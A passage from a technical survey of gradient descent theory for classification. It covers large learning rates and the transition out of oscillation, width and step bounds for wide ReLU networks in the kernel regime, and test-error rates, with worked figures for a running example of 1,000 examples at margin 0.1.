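In the plane, the weights with loss below 1/(8η) form a wedge around the max-margin direction, and the wedge widens as it extends outwards. Crawshaw and Liu studied how long gradient descent can stay outside it. Gradient descent pushes weights above the wedge down and weights below it up, so it can stay outside for long only by jumping across.

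Let a be the component of w along w*. The width of the wedge at a is proportional to γa, so a jump across it must be at least that long. Any step of length s raises a by at least γs, so a jump multiplies a by at least 1 + γ². The first step brings a to at least γη/2, and no jump is possible once a exceeds η/γ, because no step is longer than η. The ratio of these two values is 2/γ², which does not depend on η. All jumps therefore happen within about 3 ln(2/γ²)/γ² steps, or roughly 1,600 at a margin of 0.1. After the last jump, gradient descent enters the wedge within 4n/γ + 192/γ² steps.

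For the running example, the total is about 61,000 steps, however large η is. But the theorem applies only if η is at least (32/γ²) ln(256/γ²), about 32,500 here, and the examples lie in a plane.

Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that η also drops out in higher dimensions. They generated 4,096 random data sets for each combination of dimension (up to 128) and learning rate (up to 512), and no transition took more than 60 steps. Their proof does not extend to three or more dimensions, because there the region outside the wedge is connected. Instead of jumping over the wedge, the weights could go around it in small steps, which would not force a to grow.

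### Examples that take turns

Wen and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They proved that, for a fixed number of examples n and a fixed, sufficiently small margin, the worst-case transition time grows like (ln η) to the power min(n − 2, d − 2), where d is the input dimension. With two examples or in two dimensions, the exponent is zero, which agrees with Crawshaw and Liu. With three examples in three dimensions, the transition time can grow like ln η.

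Their construction starts from two examples of length one whose inner product is −0.8. An example's push is η/n times its weight, which is how far the example alone moves the weights in one step. A push of size X from the first example raises that example's output by X, which makes its next push negligible, and lowers the second example's output by 0.8X. If the second example started at the right output, it now has a large push. To undo the first example's gain of X, this push must be about 1.25X, because it moves the first example's output only 0.8 times as far. The roles then reverse, and each push is about a quarter larger than the last.

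Wen and colleagues choose the starting point so that this continues as the pushes grow from constant size to the fourth root of η/n. Each tenfold increase in η then allows about 2.6 more turns. The last turn raises the loss, which delays the transition further. They need a third example, in a third direction, only to bring the weights to the right starting point at step 1.

A further example adds another factor of ln η. Its output starts so large that its effect on the updates is negligible, but the other examples gradually lower that output as they take turns driving the updates. Each full round of turns removes a constant fraction of what remains, so the number of rounds before the new example matters is again of order ln η. The proof of the upper bound works in the opposite direction, splitting the run into intervals and projecting out one direction at a time. Each projection lowers the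 rank of the remaining examples by one and adds one factor of ln η.

Gong and Li proved a different upper bound in the same month, October 2026. In any dimension, once η passes a threshold η₀, the transition time is at most C(ln η)ᵖ, where C depends on n and the margin γ, and p depends on γ and the rank of the data. They split the oscillating phase into nested intervals whose average update directions are at angles of nearly 90° or more to each other. Novikoff's argument for the perceptron limits how many such directions can exist. If no two vectors have a positive inner product, at most 1/γ² vectors of length at most one can each have a component of at least γ along w*. Gong and Li allow slightly positive inner products, which raises the limit from 100 to 114 at γ = 0.1.

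The two results are compatible because Gong and Li give only an upper bound on the exponent, while Wen and colleagues give the exact exponent for small margins. For data of rank three with margin 0.1, p is 15, and the exact worst-case exponent is at most 1.

The lower bound of Wen and colleagues holds only when the margin is below a threshold that depends on n. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the bound's exponent, min(n − 2, d − 2), is 998, whereas Gong and Li's exponent at margin 0.1 is 228. The two theorems together therefore imply that the threshold is below 0.1 when n = 1,000.

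The lower bound uses a different data set for each learning rate, so it does not show that the transition time keeps growing with η on any one data set. For almost any fixed data set, Tyurin's limit implies that the transition time stops growing. Once η is large enough, gradient descent follows the batch perceptron until it separates the data. Every output is then a positive multiple of η, so the loss is far below 1/η. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) studies the corresponding problem with more than two classes.

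### The running example at η = 1,500

A learning rate of 1,500 is just large enough for the 1/η criterion to guarantee separation of 1,000 examples. The linear bound gives 60 × 1,500/0.01, or 9 million steps. The two-dimensional bound does not apply, because η is below 32,500.

Gong and Li's bound does not apply either, since η₀ is about 1.1 million when the data have high rank. Its constant C alone is about 6.7 billion. The bound improves on the linear one only when η exceeds 1.1 million for data of rank two, where p = 0, and about 10³⁴ for data of rank three, where p = 15. Gong and Li did not optimise C, and they make no claims about learning rates between the stability limit and η₀. We can therefore learn little about training at this size from the improvement from linear to polylogarithmic.

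The data set with one awkward example, from the discussion of small learning rates, shows how loose these bounds can be. At η = 1,500, the first step moves the weights to about (748.5, 0.15), and the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.73. The output on the awkward example is then about −733. Each later step raises it by 1.5, so gradient descent separates the data after about 490 steps, and the loss falls below 1/η at almost the same time.

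Training at η = 1,500 takes about 450 times fewer steps than at η = 1, but the training time (step size times number of steps) is more than three times as long, 735,000 instead of 220,000. It is longer because the updates from the awkward example have to reverse a larger change. A single step at η = 1,500 raises the large group's outputs to nearly 750, whereas at η = 1 they stopped at about 7.6.

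### Learning rates that follow the loss

A constant rate wastes steps late in training, because the gradient shrinks with the loss. Zhang and colleagues scale the rate up to compensate:

ηₜ = η · exp(L(wₜ)) / (exp(L(wₜ)) − 1),

which is close to η/L(wₜ) when the loss is small. This is equivalent to running gradient descent with constant rate η on a transformed loss that behaves like minus the smallest output. Its slope never exceeds one and does not vanish as the fit improves, so the proof with the two-part comparison vector still works. For every t ≥ 1/γ², the average of the weights over all steps so far has loss at most exp(−γ²η/4).

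In the running example, 100 steps are enough to separate all 1,000 examples if η is at least 2,910, which brings that bound down to (ln 2)/n. The theorem covers the averaged weights, so the latest weights may still misclassify some examples. For a linear classifier, keeping the average takes almost no extra memory or computation. Zhang and colleagues also proved that oscillation is necessary for this speed. If the loss never rises, on some data sets it falls no faster than exponentially in t, so the number of steps needed to reach a target loss ε grows with ln(1/ε). With oscillation, the loss can reach any target right after the first 1/γ² steps if η is large enough.

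Tyurin's version divides each gradient by the average example weight G, and separates the data within 1/γ² + 2 ln(2n − 1)/(ηγ²) steps. This is exactly 1/(2n) of the bound above for a constant rate. In Tyurin's experiments, the advantage depended on the data. On a data set built to be hard for the batch perceptron, the normalised method took 2 steps at rate 100 and ordinary gradient descent took 308. On an unbalanced set of clothing images, the normalised method took 311 steps and ordinary gradient descent took 538. On a balanced set, ordinary gradient descent was slightly faster, taking 2,778 steps at its best rate while the normalised method took 3,160.

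| Guarantee for n = 1,000, γ = 0.1 | Learning rate | Sufficient steps |
|---|---|---|
| First separation, constant rate | 1 | 3.2 million |
| First separation, constant rate | 1,500 | 202,000 |
| Permanent separation, Wu and colleagues | 1,500 | 9 million |
| Permanent separation in the plane, Crawshaw and Liu | at least 32,500 | 61,000 |
| Permanent separation, Gong and Li | at least about 1 million | at least 6.7 billion |
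| Separation by averaged weights, Zhang and colleagues | base rate of at least 2,910 | 100 |
| First separation, Tyurin's normalised method | base rate 1,500 | 102 |

No method of this kind can improve on order 1/γ² for every data set. Zhang and colleagues consider any algorithm whose weights are always the starting point plus a combination of the full-data gradients seen so far. They constructed data sets on which every such algorithm needs at least

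min{ln n/(8 ln 2), 1/(30γ²)}

steps to find a separator. The argument counts dimensions: each gradient adds only one new direction, and the data require many.

The minimum matters in practice because the second term is smaller only if n is at least 2 to the power 4/(15γ²), or about 100 million examples at margin 0.1. With 1,000 examples the bound is 1.2, so it only rules out separation in a single step. Zhang and colleagues cite a faster momentum method for moderate sample sizes. Its step count grows like √(ln n · ln ln n)/γ, which is smaller than 1/γ² when the margin is small and n is not enormous. They leave open the best possible step count for every combination of n and γ.

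### Two-layer networks

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, extended the two-phase analysis to networks of any width, including narrow ones for which the kernel description fails. Their network averages the outputs of m neurons with fixed signs, and they use a learning rate of mη to offset the factor 1/m. Once the loss is at most 1/(η(2 + b)), where b bounds how fast the slope of the activation function can change, it falls at every later step. This result does not require linearly separable data.

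Proving that the network reaches that level is harder, because the loss is no longer convex. Cai and colleagues assume that the inputs are linearly separable and that the slope of the activation function is at least α > 0 everywhere, so that every neuron receives some gradient. The usual activation functions φ violate the slope condition, so they replace φ(x) with cx + (1 − c)φ(x)/4, where c is at least 0.5 and most of the slope therefore comes from the linear term. Under these assumptions, the transition time is again at most linear in η and n, and a well-chosen η again gives a loss of order 1/T² after T steps.

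The constants are much larger than for linear classifiers. With a smoothed leaky ReLU with α = 0.25, the guarantee for the running example requires a budget of at least about 165 billion steps. For a similar network with linearly separable data, Zhang and colleagues showed that adaptive rates need only 1/(αγ²) steps, or 400 here, although the guarantee applies to the weights with the lowest loss so far. A linear classifier would already separate such data, so neither theorem covers the problems where a network would be useful.

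Experiments suggest that the two phases do not depend on these assumptions. Cai and colleagues trained a network of 20 neurons on the four corners of a square, where opposite corners share a label and no linear classifier can separate the classes. They also trained a four-layer network on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. In both cases, large rates made the loss oscillate and then fall steadily to a lower level than small rates reached. On the images, the larger rate also gave better test accuracy. However, the second phase needs a network that can fit the data arbitrarily well. If a sigmoid activation keeps every output between −1 and 1, the average loss cannot drop below 0.313, so it cannot reach the threshold when η is large.

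For data that are separable only through the network's initial gradients, Wu and colleagues proved a transition time of order max{η, n ln n}/γ², where γ is now the NTK margin. Their proof keeps the network in the kernel regime but lets the weights move a distance of order η/γ from initialization, so the width must grow at least as fast as η² to keep the linear approximation valid. Wu and colleagues suggest that large steps may therefore help narrower networks leave the kernel regime early in training.

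## Wide networks in the kernel regime

The step counts for fixed features apply to a neural network only if its gradients stay close to their initial values until training has separated the data. Because the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training, a proof has to show together that the loss falls and that the weights stay near their starting point, since each claim depends on the other. Ji and Telgarsky did this for the two-layer ReLU network introduced earlier, in which training adjusts the weight vector wₛ of each neuron and leaves the output signs aₛ fixed.

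### The assumption, the width and the step count

Each neuron starts with a weight vector z drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution. Ji and Telgarsky assume that some function v gives every possible z a vector v(z) of length at most one, such that

yᵢ E[v(z)ᵀxᵢ · 1(zᵀxᵢ > 0)] ≥ γ

for every training example. Here E is the average over z, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The vector v(z) is a direction in which a neuron starting at z could move. If all the neurons move this way, every output shifts towards its label at a rate of at least γ. This γ is a strict version of the NTK margin. The standard version, γ₁, limits only the average squared length of v(z), so it can be larger, but the best γ is never below γ₁².

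For a target loss ε and a failure parameter δ, define

λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ, M = 4096λ²/γ⁶, T = 2λ²/(ηε).

If the width m is at least M and the learning rate η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the training loss, averaged over the first T steps, is at most ε. During those steps no neuron's weight vector moves further than 4λ/(γ√m) from its starting point.

In the running example, take δ = 0.01 and ε just under (ln 2)/n = 0.000693, so that at least one step before T separates the data. The square root is 5.08 and the logarithm is 8.66, which gives λ ≈ 550. The theorem requires about 872 million steps and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ neurons, and holds with probability 0.97. At that width, no neuron moves further than γ²/16, or about 0.0006. With 100-dimensional inputs, storing the weights at four bytes each would take about 500 petabytes.

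These figures assume an NTK margin of 0.1. If 0.1 is only the margin of a linear classifier on the raw inputs, setting v(z) to the max-margin direction for every z guarantees an NTK margin of just 0.05, because each neuron is active on a given input with probability 1/2. The theorem then requires 3.5 billion steps and 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

### The proof

A finite network contains m random draws of z. Ji and Telgarsky give neuron s the vector uₛ = aₛv(wₛ)/√m, with wₛ at its initial value, and stack these vectors into a matrix U of length at most one. The margin of U on example i is then an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, with expected value at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average strays from its expected value. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, U classifies all n examples correctly with margin at least γ − √(2 ln(n/δ)/m). For the running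 example, 9,210 neurons are enough to preserve half of the margin, so this part of the proof is not the reason for the enormous width.

The gradient of the output on xᵢ with respect to neuron s is aₛxᵢ/√m if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. This gradient changes only when the neuron switches between active and inactive. A neuron that has moved at most R can have switched only if its initial input wₛᵀxᵢ was within R of zero. This input has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the fraction of neurons that switch is at most about 0.8R, plus a sampling error. The proof works if this fraction is at most γ²/8, or one neuron in 800 at γ = 0.1. Each switch changes the margin of U by at most 1/m, so the margin stays above 0.0975 throughout. Ji and Telgarsky use the simpler bound 3γ/4.

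As in the fixed-feature proof, the next step is to choose comparison weights with a low loss. Here they are W̄ = W₀ + λU, and three terms make up their output on an example, measured with the current gradients:

- The initial output of the network is not zero. With high probability its size is at most 5.08 on every example, and its sign may be wrong.
- The neurons that have switched change the contribution of W₀. Each of them had an initial input of at most R, so its effect is at most R/√m, and together they contribute at most λγ/2, or 27.5.
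- The rule U contributes at least 3λγ/4, or 41.2, in the right direction.

The remainder, 41.2 − 27.5 − 5.1, is about 8.7, or ln(4/ε), so the loss at W̄ is at most ε/4. The second term is why the width must be so large. Limiting the switched fraction to γ²/8 requires R ≤ γ²/16 in the proof. Since R = 4λ/(γ√m), this means m ≥ 4096λ²/γ⁶.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so f(x; W) = ⟨∇f(x; W), W⟩. This identity lets Ji and Telgarsky use the convexity of the logistic loss although the loss is not convex in the network's weights. For η ≤ 1 they obtain

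‖Wₖ₊₁ − W̄‖² ≤ ‖Wₖ − W̄‖² − ηL(Wₖ) + 2ηLₖ(W̄),

where Lₖ is the loss of the linear model whose features are the gradients at step k. With fixed features, Lₖ would be the same function at every step. Here it changes, so the loss at W̄ has to stay small under every Lₖ.

Suppose some neuron moves further than 4λ/(γ√m) before step T, and consider the first step at which this happens. Up to then, Lₖ(W̄) is at most ε/4, so summing the inequality bounds the squared distance from W̄ by λ² + ηTε/2 = 2λ². Since W̄ is at most λ from W₀, the component of the weights along U has grown by at most (1 + √2)λ. By Novikoff's argument for the perceptron, each step raises this component by at least (3γ/4)ηG, where G is the average example weight, so the sum of ηG over these steps is at most 3.22λ/γ. A neuron moves at most ηG/√m in one step, so none has moved further than 3.22λ/(γ√m), which contradicts the assumption.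 The movement bound therefore holds up to step T, and the summed inequality bounds the average loss by λ²/(ηT) + ε/2 = ε.

Bounding the sum of G directly keeps the width polylogarithmic. Earlier proofs bounded the sum of G² first and lost a factor of √t when converting this to a bound on the sum of G. Since t has to be of order 1/ε, their widths grew polynomially in 1/ε.

This proof gives 872 million steps, 95 times the 9.2 million that the same style of proof gives for fixed features with margin 0.1. The step count grows with the square of the distance from the start to the comparison weights, which is 550 here instead of 80. Most of the extra distance compensates for the switched neurons and the nonzero initial output. The remaining factor of two in the step count comes from the weaker inequality.

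### What polylogarithmic width means

For fixed γ, M grows polylogarithmically, like ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε). In the table, one quantity changes at a time and ε = (ln 2)/n throughout.

| Setting | Sufficient width | Sufficient steps at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 872 million |
| δ = 0.000001 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 billion |
| n = 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 trillion |
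| γ = 0.05 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 billion |

A thousand times more data requires only 2.5 times the width, but half the margin requires 256 times the width, because M grows like 1/γ⁸. "Polylogarithmic" describes only how the width grows with n, not the size of the constant, and it applies only if the margin does not shrink as the data set grows. The step count, by contrast, grows slightly faster than n, and widening the network beyond M does not reduce it.

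### What sets the NTK margin

Ji and Telgarsky give a lower bound on γ₁ that holds for any labels. If every pair of inputs satisfies ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≥ θ and ‖xᵢ + xⱼ‖ ≥ θ, then γ₁² ≥ θ/(100n³). With 1,000 examples and θ = 0.1, this gives only γ₁ ≥ 10⁻⁶ and γ ≥ 10⁻¹², bounds far too small for the theorem to be useful.

For random labels, Ji and Telgarsky state that γ₁ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, but their proof applies Markov's inequality the wrong way round. The random quantity that bounds γ₁² has an expected value of 1/(2n), so with probability 0.9 it is at most ten times this value. The correct bound is therefore γ₁ ≤ √(5/n), which is 0.071 for 1,000 examples instead of 0.007. The stated bound fails for orthonormal inputs, where the kernel matrix is half the identity and γ₁ equals 1/√(2n), or 0.022 for 1,000 examples, whatever the labels.

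After the correction, γ is still of order 1/√n, which changes the theorem's implications for random labels. The sufficient width then grows like n⁴ and the sufficient number of steps like n², up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 orthonormal inputs, the theorem requires at least 17 billion steps and 2 × 10²⁰ neurons.

The margin can stay much larger when the labels really depend on the inputs. In the noisy XOR task, the label depends only on the first two of the d input coordinates. It is +1 if the first is ±1 and the second is 0, and −1 if the first is 0 and the second is ±1. The remaining coordinates are random signs, and all coordinates are scaled by 1/√(d − 1) so that every input has length one. No linear classifier solves this task, because the positive and negative examples have the same average.

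Ji and Telgarsky prove that the NTK margin on this task is at least 1/(60d). Their function v depends only on the first two coordinates of a neuron's initial weights. It moves the neuron along the axis of whichever coordinate is larger in absolute value, in a direction determined by that axis and the coordinate's sign. One factor of 1/√d in the margin comes from the scaling of the inputs. The other arises because the d − 2 noise coordinates of the input usually determine whether a neuron is active, and the remaining two affect activation in only about a 1/√d fraction of the neurons.

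The task has 2ᵈ possible inputs, so 1/γ grows only like ln n even if the training set contains all of them, and the width is polylogarithmic in n. The constant 60 is loose. At d = 10, where there are 1,024 inputs, numerically evaluating the integral in the proof gives a margin of about 0.025 instead of 1/600. Because of the eighth power, this lowers the sufficient width by a factor of more than a billion, to about 8 × 10¹⁹.

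A network can also be too narrow for its initial gradients to separate the XOR data. Take four inputs that share their noise coordinates and differ only in the first two. If every neuron is active on all four or on none, the gradients are linear functions of these inputs, and no linear rule solves XOR. Ji and Telgarsky show that this activation pattern occurs with probability at least 1/2 if d ≥ 20 and m ≤ √(d − 2)/4. For d = 1,602, that means 10 neurons or fewer. The necessary width on this task therefore grows at least like 1/√γ, while the sufficient width grows like 1/γ⁸.

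The gap narrows if the only goal is for the initial gradients to separate the data. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, show that (240d)² ln(n/δ) neurons give a margin of at least 1/(120d) at initialisation. With d = 10, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 66 million neurons.

### Why the squared loss needs more width

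Most early convergence proofs for wide networks concerned the squared loss. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent fits any labels if the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix of the n training inputs is positive and the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the failure probability. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 16 because the matrix's diagonal entries are 1/2, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/2. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues added a bound on the test error and needed a width of order n⁷/ε².

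A rough calculation explains the powers of n in the required width. If the initial output is zero and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays at least λ₀/2 throughout training, the residuals shrink geometrically, and summing the steps shows that each neuron moves at most 2n/(λ₀√m). The fraction of neurons that change activation on a given input is proportional to this distance, so the largest eigenvalue of the change in the kernel matrix can be up to order n²/(λ₀√m). Keeping this below λ₀/2 requires m of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. A later analysis reached n⁴, and the first proofs had higher powers because their estimates were cruder.

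*Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki, 2019) explains why the logistic loss avoids the dependence on λ₀. Under the squared loss, outputs can overshoot their labels, so the residuals can have any pattern of signs and the kernel has to correct all of them. The logistic loss always pushes an output towards its label, so the kernel only has to act on patterns in which each entry has the sign of its label, and a positive margin is enough for that. A positive λ₀ guarantees a margin of order λ₀/n, so separability is the weaker assumption.

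Later work on the squared loss narrowed the gap in width. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved convergence when the square root of the number of weights exceeds n by a constant factor. If the constant is ignored, this means about a million weights for 1,000 examples, or 10,000 neurons with 100 inputs each. At this sample size, a condition that is polynomial in n can therefore be far weaker than a polylogarithmic one.

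*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) lowers the required width to order ln n for gradient flow, about 7 neurons here, again ignoring constants. The result requires an input dimension of order n², or a million, which makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. For exactly orthogonal inputs, the loss decays exponentially at a rate between order 1/n and order 1/√n.

### Smooth activations and the scale of the output

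Nitanda and colleagues had already proved a result for the logistic loss before Ji and Telgarsky, for networks with smooth activation functions. They multiply the sum over the neurons by 1/mᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1, and start the neurons in pairs with opposite signs so that the initial output is zero. Their theorem limits the number of steps for a given width:

T ≤ mγ²/(32ηK₂² ln 2),

where K₂ bounds the second derivative of the activation function. Within this limit, the average of G² over the run is at most (16 ln 2/(γ²T)) · (m²ᵝ⁻¹/η + K), where K depends only on the activation function. The misclassified fraction is at most 2G, so some step separates the data once this bound falls below 1/(4n²).

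Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU with K₂ = 1/4 and K = 1.56. At a margin of 0.1 and the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, a softplus network needs 8.3 billion steps to separate 1,000 examples. The sufficient width is 3.7 × 10¹² neurons with the usual output factor of 1/√m, and 1.9 million with no factor (β = 0). Without the factor, moving a neuron changes the output √m times as much, so each neuron has to move only 1/√m as far. Scaling up the output of a fixed-width model leads to the kernel regime in the same way.

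For a fixed margin, the width in this theorem grows like n² with the factor 1/√m and like n without it. If both networks use the factor, Ji and Telgarsky's width is smaller only beyond about 23,000 examples. Ji and Telgarsky's step count grows almost linearly with n, while Nitanda and colleagues' grows like n².

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, removed the polynomial dependence of the required width on n for smooth activations. Their bounds depend on g, the distance from the initial weights to some weights with training loss 1/T. A width of order g⁴ is enough for the training loss after T steps to be of order g²/T. With an NTK margin of γ, g is of order (ln T)/γ, so the required width grows like 1/γ⁴ instead of 1/γ⁸.

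### Test error and a stopping time of order n

A low test error does not require separation. For the step with the lowest training loss before T, Ji and Telgarsky bound the test error by

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

In the running example the middle term is about 700, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Reducing it to 0.1 with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 takes about 49 billion examples. But 61 million steps are then enough, far fewer than it would take to guarantee separation of so many examples. In general, a test error of ε requires on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples and 1/(γ²ε) steps, ignoring logarithms. If training uses each example in only one stochastic gradient step, the number of examples drops to order 1/(γ²ε).

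For full gradient descent stopped at ηT = n, Lei and colleagues improved the bound on the test loss, averaged over the run, to order 1/(γ²n) up to logarithms, from 1/(γ²√n) in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. They used the low training loss to tighten the statistical estimate and considered a smaller set of networks that gradient descent can reach. Ji and Telgarsky's test bound uses only a limit on how far each neuron moves, which allows a total distance of 4λ/γ from the start, or about 22,000 in the running example. Their proof also shows that gradient descent stays within √2λ of W̄, or about 780, and Lei and colleagues use a limit of this kind.

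At ηT = n, the bound on the average training loss is also of order 1/(γ²n). This exceeds the separation threshold (ln 2)/n by a factor of at least 1/γ². The theorem therefore still allows about 100 misclassified examples at a margin of 0.1, and more when the logarithms are included. For 1,000 examples the explicit bound is 19, although the loss starts at 0.693. The bound falls below this starting value only for more than 70,000 examples.

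Running the same theorem until it guarantees separation gives the second row below.

| Theorem, at n = 1,000 and NTK margin 0.1 | Activation | Sufficient steps | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU | 872 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Lei and colleagues | ReLU | 212 million | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Nitanda and colleagues, output scaled by 1/√m | softplus | 8.3 billion | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| Nitanda and colleagues, unscaled output | softplus | 8.3 billion | 1.9 million |

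Both widths grow like 1/γ⁸, but Lei and colleagues' is larger than Ji and Telgarsky's because it also contains (ln T)⁸, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ at this step count.

### Deeper networks

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024) extended the smooth-activation results to L hidden layers in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*. They bound the expected difference between test and training loss by 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps. Since the training loss falls like 1/(γ²t), this sum grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The test loss is therefore of order

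e^{O(L)}/(γ²n) + 1/(γ²T),

ignoring logarithms. Once T is of order n, the second term is no larger than the first, and further steps no longer improve the rate. This is the reason for stopping at order n, and the bound gets only slightly worse if training continues. The width grows like 1/γ to the power 6L + 4, so with two hidden layers, halving the margin multiplies it by 65,536.

Taheri and colleagues compared their bound with measurements on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using 12,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 500 softplus neurons. The predicted gap between test and training loss was close to the measured one, but they could not check whether a network of this width satisfies the condition of the theorem, and they estimated an average over training sets from a single run.

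Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) remove the exponential dependence on depth for ReLU networks in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. They obtain a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), again with ηT of order n. Their proof uses a sharper estimate of how much the output can change near the initial weights. Earlier proofs multiplied their estimate by a constant for every layer, whereas Li and colleagues control the change at a finite set of inputs that covers the input space, which adds only powers of L.

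Li and colleagues show that a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough for the training loss to fall like 1/T. Their theorem on the test loss requires a width larger by a factor of the input dimension times n³, and n³ is a billion for 1,000 examples. They leave open whether a polylogarithmic width is enough, as it is for two-layer networks.

Two-layer ReLU networks of width 128, trained on the noisy XOR task for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, had a test error of about 0.15d²/n, which matches the predicted growth with d²/n. In the experiment that varied n, however, d was 6, so there were only 64 possible inputs and a moderately large training set would contain most of the test set.

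### XOR with a learning rate as large as the width

For classifiers based on the NTK, d² is also the right order for the number of XOR examples, because none can learn the problem with fewer. Taheri and colleagues show that a network can beat this limit outside the kernel regime. They use a quadratic activation, a learning rate equal to the width m, and a fresh batch of examples at each step. To simplify the analysis, they replace the logistic loss with the linear loss −z. The part of the weights that carries the signal doubles at every step, while the error from random sampling hardly grows. The network classifies almost every input correctly after about log d steps, compared with order d² steps in the kernel regime.

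The theorem requires batches of at least d log¹⁴ d examples. Taheri and colleagues describe this as linear in d, up to logarithms, but at d = 100 the logarithmic factor is about 2 billion, so the required batch is far larger than d² = 10,000. Their experiments used much smaller batches, of 3d examples. With 20 neurons and a learning rate of 20, the number of steps needed to reach a test error below 1% grew only logarithmically with d.

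## How long the kernel description lasts

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers only a run of T steps, because the weights must keep moving as the logistic loss falls. The loss is a convex function of label times output, so if its average over the data is ε, the average of label times output is at least about ln(1/ε). In their network the gradient of the output has length at most one, so no output can change by more than the distance the weights travel. Ignoring the small initial output, the weights must therefore have moved at least about ln(1/ε) when the loss reaches ε. That is 7 for a loss of 0.001 and 28 for a loss of 10⁻¹². This distance grows slowly but without limit as the loss approaches zero, and the weights of a fixed-width network can move only so far before its neurons switch and its gradients change.

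With the squared loss, a wide enough network can stay close to its linear model indefinitely. This is because the outputs stop changing once they reach the labels, and the weights of a linear model move a distance of at most √(n/λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The required width may still be impractically large. In Zhu's verified theorem, the n⁴/λ⁴ width condition comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ neurons on small examples with a tanh activation.

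### The number of steps that a width covers

Ji and Telgarsky state their result as a width for a given target loss. Solving it for the number of steps gives the horizon that a given width covers. Write S = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε). Their condition on the width is then m ≥ 65,536 S²/γ⁸, which is the same as

S ≤ γ⁴√m/256.

The smallest target loss that a network of width m can reach under the theorem makes this an equality, so ln(4/ε) = γ⁴√m/256 − √(2 ln(4n/δ)). The theorem's step count is T = 32S²/(γ²ηε), and substituting for ε gives

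T = (8S²/(γ²η)) · exp(γ⁴√m/256 − √(2 ln(4n/δ))).

A network of width m follows the kernel description for at least exp(γ⁴√m/256) steps, up to lower-order terms. In the running example, those terms multiply this bound by about 940 at the width that guarantees separation. They matter less as the width grows.

| Width, for n = 1,000, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, η = 1 | γ⁴√m/256 | Smallest target loss | Steps covered |
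|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 9.7 | 0.039 | 7.8 million |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.7 | 0.00069 | 872 million |
| 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 27.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 55.0 | 8.7 × 10⁻²² | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

Once a network is wide enough for the theorem to apply, a little more width greatly increases the number of steps it covers. Quadrupling the width doubles the exponent in that number. Below about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ neurons, the theorem covers no target loss under 1. Even at a margin of 1/2, the largest that any data set can have under Ji and Telgarsky's definition, this minimum is 700 million neurons.

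In Taheri and colleagues' theorem for deeper networks, the required width grows as steeply with ln(1/ε) as with 1/γ. At least in the proofs, then, each extra hidden layer greatly increases the width needed for a longer training horizon.

### Unlimited steps at a fixed width

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, study fully connected and residual ReLU networks of fixed width as training time goes to infinity. Gradient flow trains every layer on the logistic loss. Let Kₜ be the network's kernel at time t, K the infinite-width kernel, and λ₀ the smallest eigenvalue of K on the n training inputs. They prove that, at any width and from any initial weights, the largest difference between Kₜ and K over all times and pairs of inputs is at least λ₀/(2n²).

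The proof is by contradiction. If Kₜ stayed close to K, the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix would stay above some positive constant C. The summed loss would then fall at a rate of at least C times the sum of the squared example weights 1/(1 + exp(zᵢ)). The loss cannot fall below zero, so these weights would have to tend to zero, which means every output would grow without bound.

It remains to show that unbounded outputs force the kernel to change. For a fully connected network this takes one inequality. The output is f(x) = wᵀa, where a holds the activations of the last hidden layer and w the output weights. The gradient with respect to w is a. The gradient with respect to the last hidden layer's biases is √(2/m) times the entries of w that belong to active neurons. The squared lengths of both gradients are part of Kₜ(x, x), and a sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the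 two numbers, so

Kₜ(x, x) ≥ 2√(2/m) · |f(x)|.

If the output grows without bound, so does the kernel, which contradicts the assumption that Kₜ stays near K.

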